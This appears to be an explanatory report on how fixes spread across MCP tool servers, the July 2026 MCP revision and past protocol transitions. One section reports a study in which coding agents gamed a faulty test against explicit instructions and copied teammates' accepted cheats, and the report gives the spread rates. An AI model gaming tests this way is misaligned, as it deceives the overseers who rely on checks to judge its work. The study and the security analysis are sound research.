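Kraishan suggests that client software record a server's host and packages when the user first installs it, then alert the user if either changes. A client developer could add this without waiting for the registry or any other client. Plugin4Shell shows that the client would also have to check what it actually receives. However, a user who refuses every unexpected change will also miss some repairs. At present, a developer who fixes a remote server can protect everyone who uses it without their noticing.

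Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1%. A manual check of a sample showed that many warnings were false, which reduced the estimate to about 7.6%. The most common problem was accepting connections from anyone. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning, perhaps because careless developers are more likely to cause both. The scan found no clear case of hidden instructions in a tool's description, although it could have missed disguised ones.

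The census provides little information about servers outside the official registry and covers a single point in time. A third of the registered servers had no code that Kraishan could scan, often because they listed no usable repository. In 2,548 cases, the listed repository no longer existed, so anyone who found a flaw in one of those servers might have trouble finding its developer. One person did all the manual checking, and another reviewer might have reached somewhat different estimates. The registry was less than a year old. At least half of the repositories had received an update within about two weeks, which suggests that many servers have few users but are not yet abandoned.

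#### What answers on the public Internet

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) examined running servers instead of registry entries. In four scans during July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public Internet and tested 414 of them. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the system of digital keys that attackers exploited in the Drift theft.

Some of the 91.8% of servers counted as lacking OAuth used other kinds of keys, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let visitors use tools without any credentials. The 91.8% figure probably also overstates how rare OAuth is, because Padilla excluded servers that rejected the scanner with an authentication error. Kraishan's much lower figure for open servers measures something different, because it is based on patterns in source code.

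Many servers disappeared before anyone could check whether their developers had repaired them. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Some were probably temporary test versions, and the same faulty code could reappear at another address. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, only nine had disappeared, though that is a small group to generalize from.

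Padilla reported 68 flaws to the people responsible for the servers. Some fixed them within 24 hours, others hadn't replied after weeks, and a few had stopped maintaining projects that were still running. Final response rates weren't available yet because many of the 90-day periods for private repair were still open. The early results suggest that the share of flaws without a response will be higher than the 5.7% in the Tongji study.

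Padilla's scans also cover a limited set of servers. They exclude those that run on users' own computers, which may be the majority, and the 640 confirmed servers are a small part of the roughly 21,000 that the scanning company Censys detected in May. Padilla worked alone and confirmed the reported flaws by hand, but the automated tests behind the broader counts can produce false alarms.

Kraishan and Padilla both recommend changing the defaults in the software kits that developers use to build MCP servers. Padilla notes that developers originally ran these servers on their own machines, where the operating system provided some protection. The standard setup now makes it easy to put a server on the Internet without requiring visitors to identify themselves. If the kits required authentication by default, new servers would be safer even if their developers knew little about security. Existing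 servers would change only when someone updated them, and an abandoned one would continue to accept anyone until its hosting company shut it down.

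## The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a version of the protocol that is incompatible with earlier ones. Developers had asked for it mainly because the old design made busy servers expensive and awkward to run. The maintainers had time to plan the change, which was not an emergency repair, but thousands of separate operators still each had to make it in their own software.

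### One request instead of two

Suppose a company runs ten copies of a server that looks up invoices, and a *load balancer* distributes incoming requests among them. Under the previous version of the protocol, from November 2025, a client had to send an introductory message before any other request, and the copy that answered gave it a session number. The other nine copies had no record of that session, so the company had to route each client's requests to the same copy every time or keep all the sessions in a database that every copy could read.

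The new version has no introduction and no session. Each request contains everything a server needs to answer it.

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The client sends an "initialize" request with its protocol version and abilities, and the server returns a session number | None |
| Request for invoices | The client names the tool and attaches the session number | The client names the tool and states its protocol version and abilities |
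| Who can answer | The copy that issued the number, or any copy that can read the shared database | Any copy |

When an old client sends "initialize" to a server that supports only the new version, the server rejects it. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) warns that old clients have "no fall-forward mechanism", so they can't then try the new form. A client that supports only the new version also fails with an old server, because it sends its request without opening a session. The old server may return an error, not respond, or process the request under the old rules. Clients and servers that support both versions work with old and new software.

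Servers also had to change how they ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files. Before, a server could hold the connection open and wait for the answer. Now it replies that it needs input, and the client sends the original request again with the answer attached.

The new version also tightens the rules for logging in. One agent may use dozens of tool servers, each with its own login service. In a *mix-up attack*, a malicious service tricks the client into handing over a login code that an honest service issued. Login services should now include their name in each reply, and the client must check that name against the service it meant to use. The check doesn't work if the honest service omits its name, which the rules still allow. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a future version is expected to make clients reject replies without a name.

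### Ten weeks to prepare

The maintainers froze the text of the release candidate on 21 May, about ten weeks before the final version, to give developers of clients and software kits time to test it on real work. Beta versions of the Python, TypeScript, Go and C# kits came out before the final text, and all four finished kits supported the new version on release day. Developers who had written their own client code instead of using an official kit would have to update it themselves.

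The project also maintains a conformance suite, a set of automated tests that check whether software follows the specification. Under a new rule, a proposed change to the protocol can't become final until the suite includes a test for it.

For future changes, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) requires a feature to stay in the specification for at least twelve months after a released version marks it as deprecated. That gives kit developers about one six-month release cycle to support the replacement and everyone else another to adopt it. If attackers are exploiting a feature and there is no other remedy, the maintainers can cut the period to 90 days. In March 2025, before this policy, the project added a way to send several requests together, then removed it that June without notice.

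The July 2026 revision deprecated three features, including one that let a server use the client's language model. The next version, previously planned for December, is now due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If releases then follow every six months, the first version that could remove those features would arrive around September 2027.

The notice period did not cover the most disruptive change, the removal of the opening exchange and the session, which the maintainers made immediately and called a "clean break". The old specification remains available and the main kits still support it, so the old exchange will last as long as operators use it. The project's documents also give different timelines for removing HTTP+SSE, an older method of connecting to remote servers. Delimarsky's policy allows its removal three months after the policy became final, but the release announcement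 promises a year.

### What the maintainers can enforce

In April 2026, Den Delimarsky of Anthropic became the second of two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone can propose a change, but a company that opposes one has to persuade the small group of core maintainers.

The MCP maintainers can't make anyone use the latest version. Their main sanction applies to the official software development kits. A kit in the top tier must warn developers when they use a deprecated feature, and may lose its rank if it persistently fails to do so. A company whose product still uses the 2025 version faces no comparable penalty. The maintainers also can't block that version across a whole network, as ARPANET's managers could with their old protocol, because they don't run one.

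A large agent vendor could apply more pressure by refusing to connect to old servers, much as Chrome will warn users away from sites with certain certificates. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, and millions of people use them every day. But Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) set no date for Claude to stop supporting the old version.

Even the large companies don't want to support old versions forever. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, some of them called such support "corrosive tech debt".

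### Serving old and new clients together

GitHub hosts software projects and runs an MCP server that lets agents work with them. The server supported the new version before the official release. GitHub (2026) describes three changes. GitHub removed the database that stored sessions, which had required a write whenever a client connected and a read on every call. The server also stopped opening every message to find the values it needs for logging and detecting leaked passwords, since the new version puts them in headers outside the message. GitHub also rebuilt the server's login prompts to work as separate requests, and a wrapper in the official Go kit makes those prompts work with both old and new clients.

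GitHub could therefore save money without waiting for its users to update. Unlike dual running in IPv6, the change was incrementally deployable.

Other developers also kept supporting old clients. The Java framework Quarkus accepts both versions at the same address, so a company can update its clients one at a time. The database company pgEdge added the new version without changing its code for old clients.

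The savings are smaller for a server that really needs to remember what each client has done. The Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript guide, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, suggests sending old clients to the existing server code and new ones to separate code. An operator that does this must keep its session storage until the last old client leaves, which is closer to the position of a network running both IPv4 and IPv6.

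Clients that can use both versions have to find out which one a server supports. The TypeScript kit can send a test request and fall back to the old exchange if the request fails. But some local servers, including those built with the official Rust kit, shut down when they receive anything before "initialize". The TypeScript kit gets around this by starting a disposable copy of the server for the test. Other old servers don't respond at all, so the client has to wait for the request to time out before it can connect.

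### Announcements, software and actual use

Companies quickly announced support for the new version. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* lists GitHub, Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and others, and concludes that the ecosystem adopted it "almost immediately". The foundation oversees MCP, and its evidence comes mostly from companies' own announcements. Several of these companies sell hosting for MCP servers, so they had good reason to be ready on release day.

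Companies can also announce support before their products have it. On release day, Anthropic wrote that support would reach Claude products "soon", but according to the foundation, Cloudflare's own MCP servers were already handling each request without a session.

An operator who has the new software may not be using the new protocol. In the new TypeScript kit, ordinary clients and servers keep using the 2025 protocol until a developer explicitly turns on the new one. A developer can install the latest kit, pass every test and send exactly the same messages as before. This default protects products from breaking, but it means that downloads of the kit don't show how many operators have switched.

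By early December 2026, more than four months after the new version's release, nobody had published a measured share of servers or clients using it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports growth only in total use. Calls to MCP tools from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August, reaching 98 times their January level. The foundation says the new design helped companies handle this traffic, but doesn't say how many of the calls used it. The growth had also begun well before July, while OpenAI was making more tools available in ChatGPT.

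Researchers could measure part of the transition by asking servers on the public Internet which versions they support, since every server that supports the new version must answer that request. Finding the servers would take some work, because no single source of addresses covers them adequately. Padilla had to combine eleven sources for the July scans. A scan would also miss servers on users' own computers and would not cover clients. Hosting companies and agent vendors could fill some of these gaps, since every request in the new format includes the protocol version.

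### What the conformance tests missed

For the migration, GitHub recommends pointing its AI coding agent, Copilot, at a project and giving it the conformance tests so that it can check its own changes. GitHub doesn't report how much of its own migration an AI tool wrote. Willison (2026) gives a clearer example in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*. Willison, an independent developer, built three MCP tools in the week of the release, one of them with help from OpenAI's Codex. Another was a plugin that Willison had already tried to build about three times. Willison credits the simpler protocol for finally getting a version worth releasing, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI.

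This approach depends on how much the tests catch. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 specification with the Python and TypeScript kits of the time, and confirmed 13 requirements that the Python kit did not enforce and 19 that the TypeScript kit did not. Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite.

The suite mainly sends correct messages and examines the replies, but most of the gaps appear only when a message is wrong. For example, the specification limits a number to between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1,001. Sun and colleagues then sent malformed web addresses to 32 public servers from companies including Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted them in the opening exchange. But when the malformed address was for something the server had to fetch, 15 of the 21 servers that offered this function rejected it. Most of the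 gaps concern the format of a value, so many are probably harmless unless other code depends on the kit to check it.

The study doesn't show how well the July 2026 kits follow the new specification, because its tests used older kits and ended by 10 July. The suite has probably improved since then too. Still, the results give developers a reason not to treat a pass as proof of compliance, especially if the same suite is the only check on AI-written code. Asking another AI to review the code may not be enough. A language model in the study flagged 39 places where a kit seemed to break a rule about behaviour, but the researchers confirmed only five after examining the full code and running tests.

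### Who gains from moving

The first companies to announce support were mostly those with the most to gain. An operator with many copies of a server can drop its session database and use ordinary web hosting. Supabase, a database company whose server already worked without sessions, can now ask users to confirm a step such as deleting data, which was difficult before. But other parts of the system now have to keep track of application data and handle repeated requests, according to InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026). If a connection fails just after a payment, for example, the server has to recognise the second attempt to avoid charging the customer twice.

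The revision does very little for a hobbyist who runs one copy of a server. Quarkus welcomed the change but says the old sessions were fine for that setup. A server on a user's own computer also has no load balancer to simplify. The old version could survive much as IPv4 has, because these operators can stay with it as long as popular clients support it, and the makers of those clients have a reason to keep supporting it as long as useful old servers exist.

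The maintainers bundled cheaper hosting with stricter login rules, and Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira's work on bundling suggests that the attractive part might help the other spread. But server operators get the cheaper hosting, while client developers have to add most of the login checks. In the TypeScript kit, developers must turn on those checks separately, so a client can use the new message format without them. The checks also do nothing for a server that has no login, and Padilla notes that the specification makes OAuth optional.

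The speed of the July announcements is therefore good evidence that large operators can change a shared protocol within weeks when it saves them money. It is much weaker evidence that they would act as quickly on a security repair that mainly benefits others. The maintainers could also discuss this change in public for months because the old sessions were a nuisance, not a secret weakness. A ten-week public trial of a fix for a serious shared flaw would give attackers ten weeks to study the fix.

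## What separates the fast repairs from the slow ones

Operators have made quick repairs for different reasons. GitHub supported MCP's July revision before its official release and saved money by doing so. ARPANET's hosts changed protocols because the network's owner would otherwise have cut them off, and companies fixed date faults to keep their own payrolls running. The table compares eleven repairs on seven features that might account for their speed.

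| Repair | Does an idle operator suffer? | Does it help before others act? | Is there a date nobody can move? | Who can deliver most of it? | Can anyone compel laggards? | Do the parties agree on the fault and who fixes it? | Can others see who has finished? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | If it is growing | A little | No | Thousands of networks | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Half of Google's users after 27 years |
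| Route origin checks | If hijacked | Yes, now that big carriers filter | No | A few carriers filter, thousands of holders sign | Rarely | Yes | Mostly | Half of IPv4 routes after 12 years |
| Path signing (BGPsec) | If hijacked | No | No | Thousands of networks | No | On the fault only | Partly | Hardly used |
| Year 2000 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Each organisation | In some industries | Yes | Partly | Little disruption |
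| ARPANET's switch to TCP | Once cut off | No | Yes, for the hosts | A few hundred hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finished within months of the date |
| DNS patch | Yes | Yes | No | A few makers write it, every operator installs it | No | Yes | Yes | About three servers in four after four months |
| Post-quantum encryption on the web | Perhaps years later | Yes | No | A few browser makers and web hosts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Half of Cloudflare's human traffic within 15 months of the standard |
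| Post-quantum certificates | Not yet | No | No | Every website, then the browser makers | Yes, browsers | On the fault only | Yes | Barely begun |
| STDIO commands in MCP | Its users do | Yes | No | The kits' maintainers for many products, otherwise each developer | No | No | No | Some products patched |
| Plugin4Shell | Its users do | Yes | No | Four vendors | No | Mostly | Partly | Two of four within ten weeks |
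| MCP's July revision | If its servers are busy | Yes, for busy servers | No | Large vendors and hosts, for most of the traffic | No | Yes | Partly | Quick announcements, actual use unknown |

The entry for early benefit from route checks would have been "no" in 2013, because hardly any networks filtered and a signature protected almost nobody. Once the large carriers were filtering, a new signature protected its holder immediately, so the same repair was more useful to operators who adopted it later.

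The organisations that ran ARPANET's hosts had to plan for a date they couldn't change, although the network's managers could have moved it and did grant exemptions.

Year 2000 repairs were only partly visible to outsiders, despite the quarterly reports, because most organisations assessed their own work. The GAO recommended independent verification of the joint tests for the most important federal processes, which would have been unnecessary if outsiders could already see who had finished.

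### Deadlines, emergencies and agreement

A deadline works only if missing it has consequences. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes a 2008 plan for the move to IPv6 that included a timeline, which operators did not follow. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the Internet's technical direction, published this general account of how protocols replace one another.

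Countries put different amounts of effort into preparing their computers for 1 January 2000, even though nobody could postpone the date. Some with similar numbers of computers spent very different amounts. John Koskinen, who led the US effort, attributed the lack of serious trouble in developing countries partly to their lighter reliance on digital technology (Office of International Information Programs, 2000). He also thought they had learned from countries that started earlier. Countries facing the same deadline differed in how much they had to lose and how much work they had left.

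A deadline can also encourage repairs that last only a little beyond it. O'Gara (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing, a shortcut that left two-digit years in place. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* quotes a programmer who said some of those systems were still running in January 2020 and were treating the year as 1920.

Many operators were slow to fix the DNS flaw of 2008, even though it was an emergency. In *Patching Nameservers in Austria*, Lendl (2008) found that on 24 July, the day after working attack code became public, operators in Austria had patched only 15% of the country's busy resolvers. Another 12% had been safe beforehand. These figures miss some last-minute patches, because Lendl counted a resolver as patched only after more than one day of clear improvement. In *Fourteen Years in the Life*, Hilton, Deccio and Davis (2023)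 examined queries that reached one of the Internet's root servers between 2008 and 2021. In the final year, more than 4% of resolvers still had neither random ports nor several other protections.

DNS also provides the best evidence that agreement on a fix is not enough. The Internet Systems Consortium (2008), which makes the server program BIND, called random ports a temporary workaround and DNSSEC the only long-term fix. Paul Vixie wrote much the same on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American network operators' group. In 2025, 36% of users' queries went through resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures, but only 7% of domains had working signatures. CircleID, which quotes these figures, points out that people often cite the larger number as though it measured how many domain owners had deployed DNSSEC.

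Operators also disagreed about details even when they agreed on a goal. Registries in Sweden, Switzerland and several other countries already automate part of the DNSSEC work for domain owners. The registry for .com, which accounts for 42% of all domains, can't do so without ICANN's approval. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) attributes the delay in automating .com to small differences between the national systems.

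Sweden's experience with DNSSEC suggests that agreement on a fix needs financial support. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Internet Technology Adoption and Transition (ITAT)* (Lear, 2014) describes how the country's registry first charged domain owners extra for DNSSEC, which did not work very well. The registry then paid for better software and rewarded the companies that sell domains for getting them signed, while the government gave local communities money to sign theirs. Other workshop participants doubted that every registry could afford to do the same.

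### Combinations that fit the cases

Most of the quick repairs benefited each operator whatever the others did, and they either required very little work or averted a serious loss on a known date. The DNS patch and post-quantum encryption required little work from operators because software makers had already done most of it. Many Year 2000 repairs were expensive, but a company that skipped them could expect its own programs to fail.

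ARPANET's switch had neither advantage. It succeeded because the managers could make staying behind more trouble than changing, and because there were few enough hosts to deal with individually.

Both combinations also require agreement on what to change and who should change it. That agreement was missing in the STDIO dispute, so many developers had no reason to think they were the ones who should make the change.

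The slow repairs have neither combination. Most networks gain little from IPv6 until others have moved, and nobody can switch off IPv4. BGPsec has the same weakness, more severely. The exceptions among the slow cases also fit this pattern. T-Mobile and Reliance Jio moved to IPv6 early because their own growth made it worthwhile, and China's route signatures multiplied when one registry published them for the big carriers.

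Favourable conditions evidently make a quick repair possible but do not guarantee it. In the case of Plugin4Shell, two of the four vendors had not made the one-line fix by late September, although neither had to wait for anyone else. Perhaps these two benefited too indirectly from making it, since the danger fell on their users.

Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) is a fairer test of the pattern than the cases in the table, because the pattern was not drawn from it. ECN, standardised in 2001, lets a router mark packets to signal congestion instead of dropping them. It helps only if the computers at both ends and a router between them use it. Early trials crashed some home routers, firewalls began removing the marks or dropping the packets, and adoption stalled.

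In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN by default whenever the other computer requested it. Thaler reports that support among the million most popular websites rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Few website owners can have chosen this deliberately. A handful of suppliers had removed nearly all the effort and risk, as browser makers later did for post-quantum encryption. But most users' computers still did not request ECN, so the websites' support was largely unused.

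These eleven cases don't establish a law. Seven yes-or-no features allow 128 combinations, and eleven cases can show at most eleven of them, so many other rules would fit equally well. The cases are also well known, whereas a repair that a few dozen companies completed without trouble rarely gets a written history. The same engineers and networks dealt with several of these problems, so the cases aren't independent. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can influence a doubtful entry.

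Whether a repair counts as fast depends on the start date. The DNS patch took months counting from its joint release in July 2008, but djbdns had already used random ports for years.

### Would a failure in progress be different?

IPv6 and BGP security are upgrades to a network that still works, so they may be poor guides to how operators behave when something is failing. *Path Aware Networking* (Dawkins, 2021) catalogues attempts to let computers use information about the routes their traffic takes. Most of these attempts failed or had little success, and the paper describes "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" as a best current practice on today's Internet. An operator has a much better reason to act when its customers are complaining than when it has only read about a better protocol.

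Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, support part of this objection. They advise designers to aim at a critical and imminent problem, because companies that need a solution badly enough will adopt it as soon as it exists. Their example is NAT, an address-sharing method that relieved each network's shortage but left the Internet as a whole short of addresses.

The shortage of IPv4 addresses got operators to act, but the quickest relief did not require them to replace IPv4 with IPv6. When the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out, many operators responded by sharing and buying addresses. IPv6 use did not grow significantly until a few years after the regional registries had run out too.

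Random ports and windowing were workarounds of the same kind. They were reasonable choices because they helped sooner than the full repairs would have.

To keep workarounds from becoming permanent, the Internet Architecture Board recommended in 2002 that technologies for coping with NAT be short-term fixes with a plan for withdrawing them. Thaler acknowledges that such technologies still reduced the incentive to adopt IPv6. Somebody has to carry out a withdrawal plan, and an operator gains nothing by giving up a workaround that still works.

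The objection is strongest when the same work relieves the harm and removes the fault, because an emergency should then speed up the repair of the whole system. A customer that replaced its stolen keys after the Drift breach did both at once, as did a company that corrected its payroll program. The harm also has to affect the operator that can fix the fault. When a false route diverts a bank's traffic, the bank suffers, but other networks have to reject the route.

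A workaround can be worth having even when it delays a better fix. Without random ports, users might have waited decades for DNSSEC to protect them. If the remaining risk is small, the workaround may even restore the system to an acceptable state. The danger is that each operator judges what is acceptable by the problems it still has itself, although much of the remaining risk may fall on others.

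### What earlier accounts had noticed

Most of the seven features appear in general accounts written before the AI cases. Thaler and Aboba concluded from case studies that a protocol's initial success depended most on meeting a real need and being incrementally deployable, and much less on good technical design. WEP, an early encryption method for Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but spread widely because each wireless network could adopt it alone. Multicast, which sends one stream to many receivers without repeating it for each, made little progress between networks. It needed support from every router along the way, while most of the benefit went to the applications.

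Thaler's later account covers dates for removing old technology, ways to measure progress, and regulation that makes it costly to stay behind. Thaler also warns that a well-funded opponent can make a transition much harder, which is closely related to whether the parties agree. Neither account has much on cases like the STDIO dispute, in which the parties disagree about whether there is a fault.

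Thaler also emphasises the fear of losing customers to a rival, which the table leaves out. A website that turned on IPv6 alone risked becoming unreachable for users with faulty IPv6 connections, who could then go to a competitor. In 2011, the non-profit Internet Society brought competitors together for World IPv6 Day, a one-day trial after which everyone could switch back. Some participants found no problems and left IPv6 on. For the permanent launch in 2012, large access providers aimed to enable IPv6 for at least 1% of their users. This arrangement resembled an assurance contract but was looser. It helped the participants begin using IPv6, but it didn't persuade the rest of the Internet to complete the move.

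These accounts are only partly independent. Thaler worked on both general accounts, and Dawkins recommends both and says that several of its own lessons reflect them. All three also draw on much of the same Internet history. They make it less likely that the seven features fit only these eleven cases, but they are weaker evidence than separate studies of other industries would be.

### Reaching most operators or all of them

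Some faults do most of their damage while they are common, so repairing most of the system removes most of the harm. The DNS patch was largely worthwhile even with a quarter of servers unpatched. Limiting the harm from false routes takes even fewer repairs, provided the largest carriers make them.

Other repairs, such as post-quantum certificates and BGPsec, give little protection until almost everyone has adopted them, because an attacker can use the old method as long as others accept it. Thaler warns that running two protocols side by side doubles the number of places to attack, and that an attacker can force the use of the weaker one by pretending not to understand the stronger. According to Lear's report, participants at the 2013 workshop noted that a substantial amount of web traffic still used Triple DES, an old encryption method, because so much old software remained in use.

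In some upgrades, the old and new versions can coexist without harm. HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, wasn't meant to eliminate its predecessor, and a website that keeps the old version is only slower. But when the old version contains the fault, little may have changed even after most operators adopt the new one. If attackers need only one way in and 96% of a thousand operators make the repair, attackers can still use any of the remaining forty.

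Better incentives may not work on those forty, who may not know about the fault or may have nobody to fix it. Somebody has to contact them, make the change for them or stop accepting the old method. In American television, the communications regulator had the authority to end the old method, and it set 12 June 2009 as the date for ending analogue broadcasts. Where no such authority exists, the other operators may be able to limit the harm an unrepaired one can do to them, as the large carriers do when they reject invalid routes.

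## Which pattern a failure among AI agents would follow

How long a failure among AI agents lasts will depend heavily on who has to repair it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, but nobody can do the same for the thousands of tool servers that agents connect to.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, sorts agent failures by what goes wrong. Its nine classes include hidden instructions, corrupted memory and malicious plugins, and one incident can belong to several. This helps people who design defences, but it doesn't show who can end the failure. Sorting failures by where they have to be repaired makes them easier to compare with the earlier cases.

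### Hosted models and agent products

Fixing a fault in a hosted model most resembles ARPANET's switch to TCP, because the owner can withdraw the old version. Developers often tie a product to one version of a model to keep its behaviour from changing unexpectedly, so they don't get a corrected version automatically. But the provider can stop serving the faulty version, much as ARPANET's managers blocked NCP. Customers have less to do than ARPANET's hosts did, since they only have to check that their products work with the new model.

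A fault in an agent product is closer to the DNS flaw of 2008. The vendor writes a fix, and each customer installs it or lets the product update itself. Four vendors had to fix Plugin4Shell, but a more widespread flaw could involve many more. Chen and colleagues list sixteen agent systems and say the list is incomplete. The makers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Baidu and Huawei, and volunteers maintain two of the systems. A joint release would be harder to arrange among all of them than among four American companies.

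### Protocols and the long tail of tools

Suppose attackers find a way to impersonate tool servers, and a new version of MCP requires each server to prove its identity. A server that adopts the new version gains little while agents still accept the old one, because attackers can still use the old version to impersonate it. Websites have the same problem with post-quantum certificates. The makers of a few popular agents could force the change by refusing the old version, but the first maker to do so would lose tools that its rivals still offered.

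Faults in individual tool servers resemble those in the DNS resolvers that remained unprotected more than a decade after the patch, because some developers will never reply to reports of a fault. An agent vendor can still block a dangerous server for its own users, much as the large carriers reject invalid routes, but those users then lose the tool. Chen and colleagues found that research on withdrawing an agent's permissions is still weak, so an operator that needs to withdraw them quickly has little tested guidance.

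### Cheating that agents copy from one another

An agent may also misbehave because of what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each had one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricking the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. Cheating included writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

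The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, with about four-fifths of the agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. These results are all for gpt-5.6-luna but come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

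| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

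The note about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

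Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

These results suggest that one operator's repair might not last if its neighbours haven't made the same repair. This is an inference, because Vaid didn't repair any agents and no separate companies took part. Suppose two companies' agents work on the same code. The first company deletes every cheat from its records and restarts its agents, but they still read the second company's code, which contains cheats that passed its checks. Telling the repaired agents not to cheat may not be enough, since Vaid's agents already had that instruction.

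The network results give a rough idea of how quickly the problem could return. Suppose one in ten outside agents still cheats, and each repaired agent reads the work of six outside agents chosen at random. About 47% of the repaired agents would see at least one cheat (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>). If 44% of those agents and 2% of the rest cheated, about 22% of the repaired agents would be cheating again. The real figure could be lower, because Vaid's 44% rate comes from a group in which some agents had seen several cheats.

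The closest earlier case is the exchange of dates between organisations before 2000, when a repaired program could still receive bad data from a partner's unrepaired one. But a bad date didn't undo the repair or make the program produce the same error for others, whereas an agent that copies a cheat can become the example the next agent copies.

Other results from the study suggest the problem may be easier to contain. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. An operator that can control what its agents read may therefore be able to make a repair last.

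A model provider might also be able to make agents less likely to copy cheats. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often such cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use.

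### Reasons to expect a quick repair

Many organisations' agents are likely to depend on the same few model providers, so a fix by one provider could reach thousands of operators that have never heard of the fault. Internet engineers had no such central point from which to replace IPv4.

Governments can also pressure those providers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever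 is higher.

The American order shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly. It is weaker evidence about repairs, because withdrawing a model also stops the legitimate work that depends on it. Neither government can use these powers over a model provider to make an independent developer fix a tool server.

AI could also reduce the work that repairs take. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported using Claude for *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, in which Claude found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Such work used to be extremely slow, and verifying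 seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

Cheaper repairs could change operators' incentives. In the ten-operator coordination game, a repair that costs 4 pays for itself once four others have adopted it. If it cost 1, one other adopter would be enough. When operators can free-ride, each gains 1 from its own repair, so if the cost fell below 1, each would make the repair regardless of what the others did.

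A proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove. For example, Claude proved that certain test programs for one of the libraries could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof wouldn't show whether an agent should have asked a person before placing an order.

AI-written patches also need checking. Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through* describes a test in which researchers at the password company 1Password had two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, generate 6,080 patches for six known flaws. Of these patches, 26% were clean successes, while 49.3% left at least one way to attack the software. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw by changing what the application did. With correct guidance, the success rate rose to 65%. A clean patch cost about $6.74, including the failed attempts, but that price is low only if somebody can tell which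 patches are clean. Both models were older than the best ones now available.

AI is giving software maintainers more faults to deal with. The file-copying project rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. Its maintainer, quoted in Willison (2026), thought about three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign CVE numbers, up from two or three days before the surge. Making patches easier to write won't help much if the same few people have to review them all.

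### Reasons to expect a slow one

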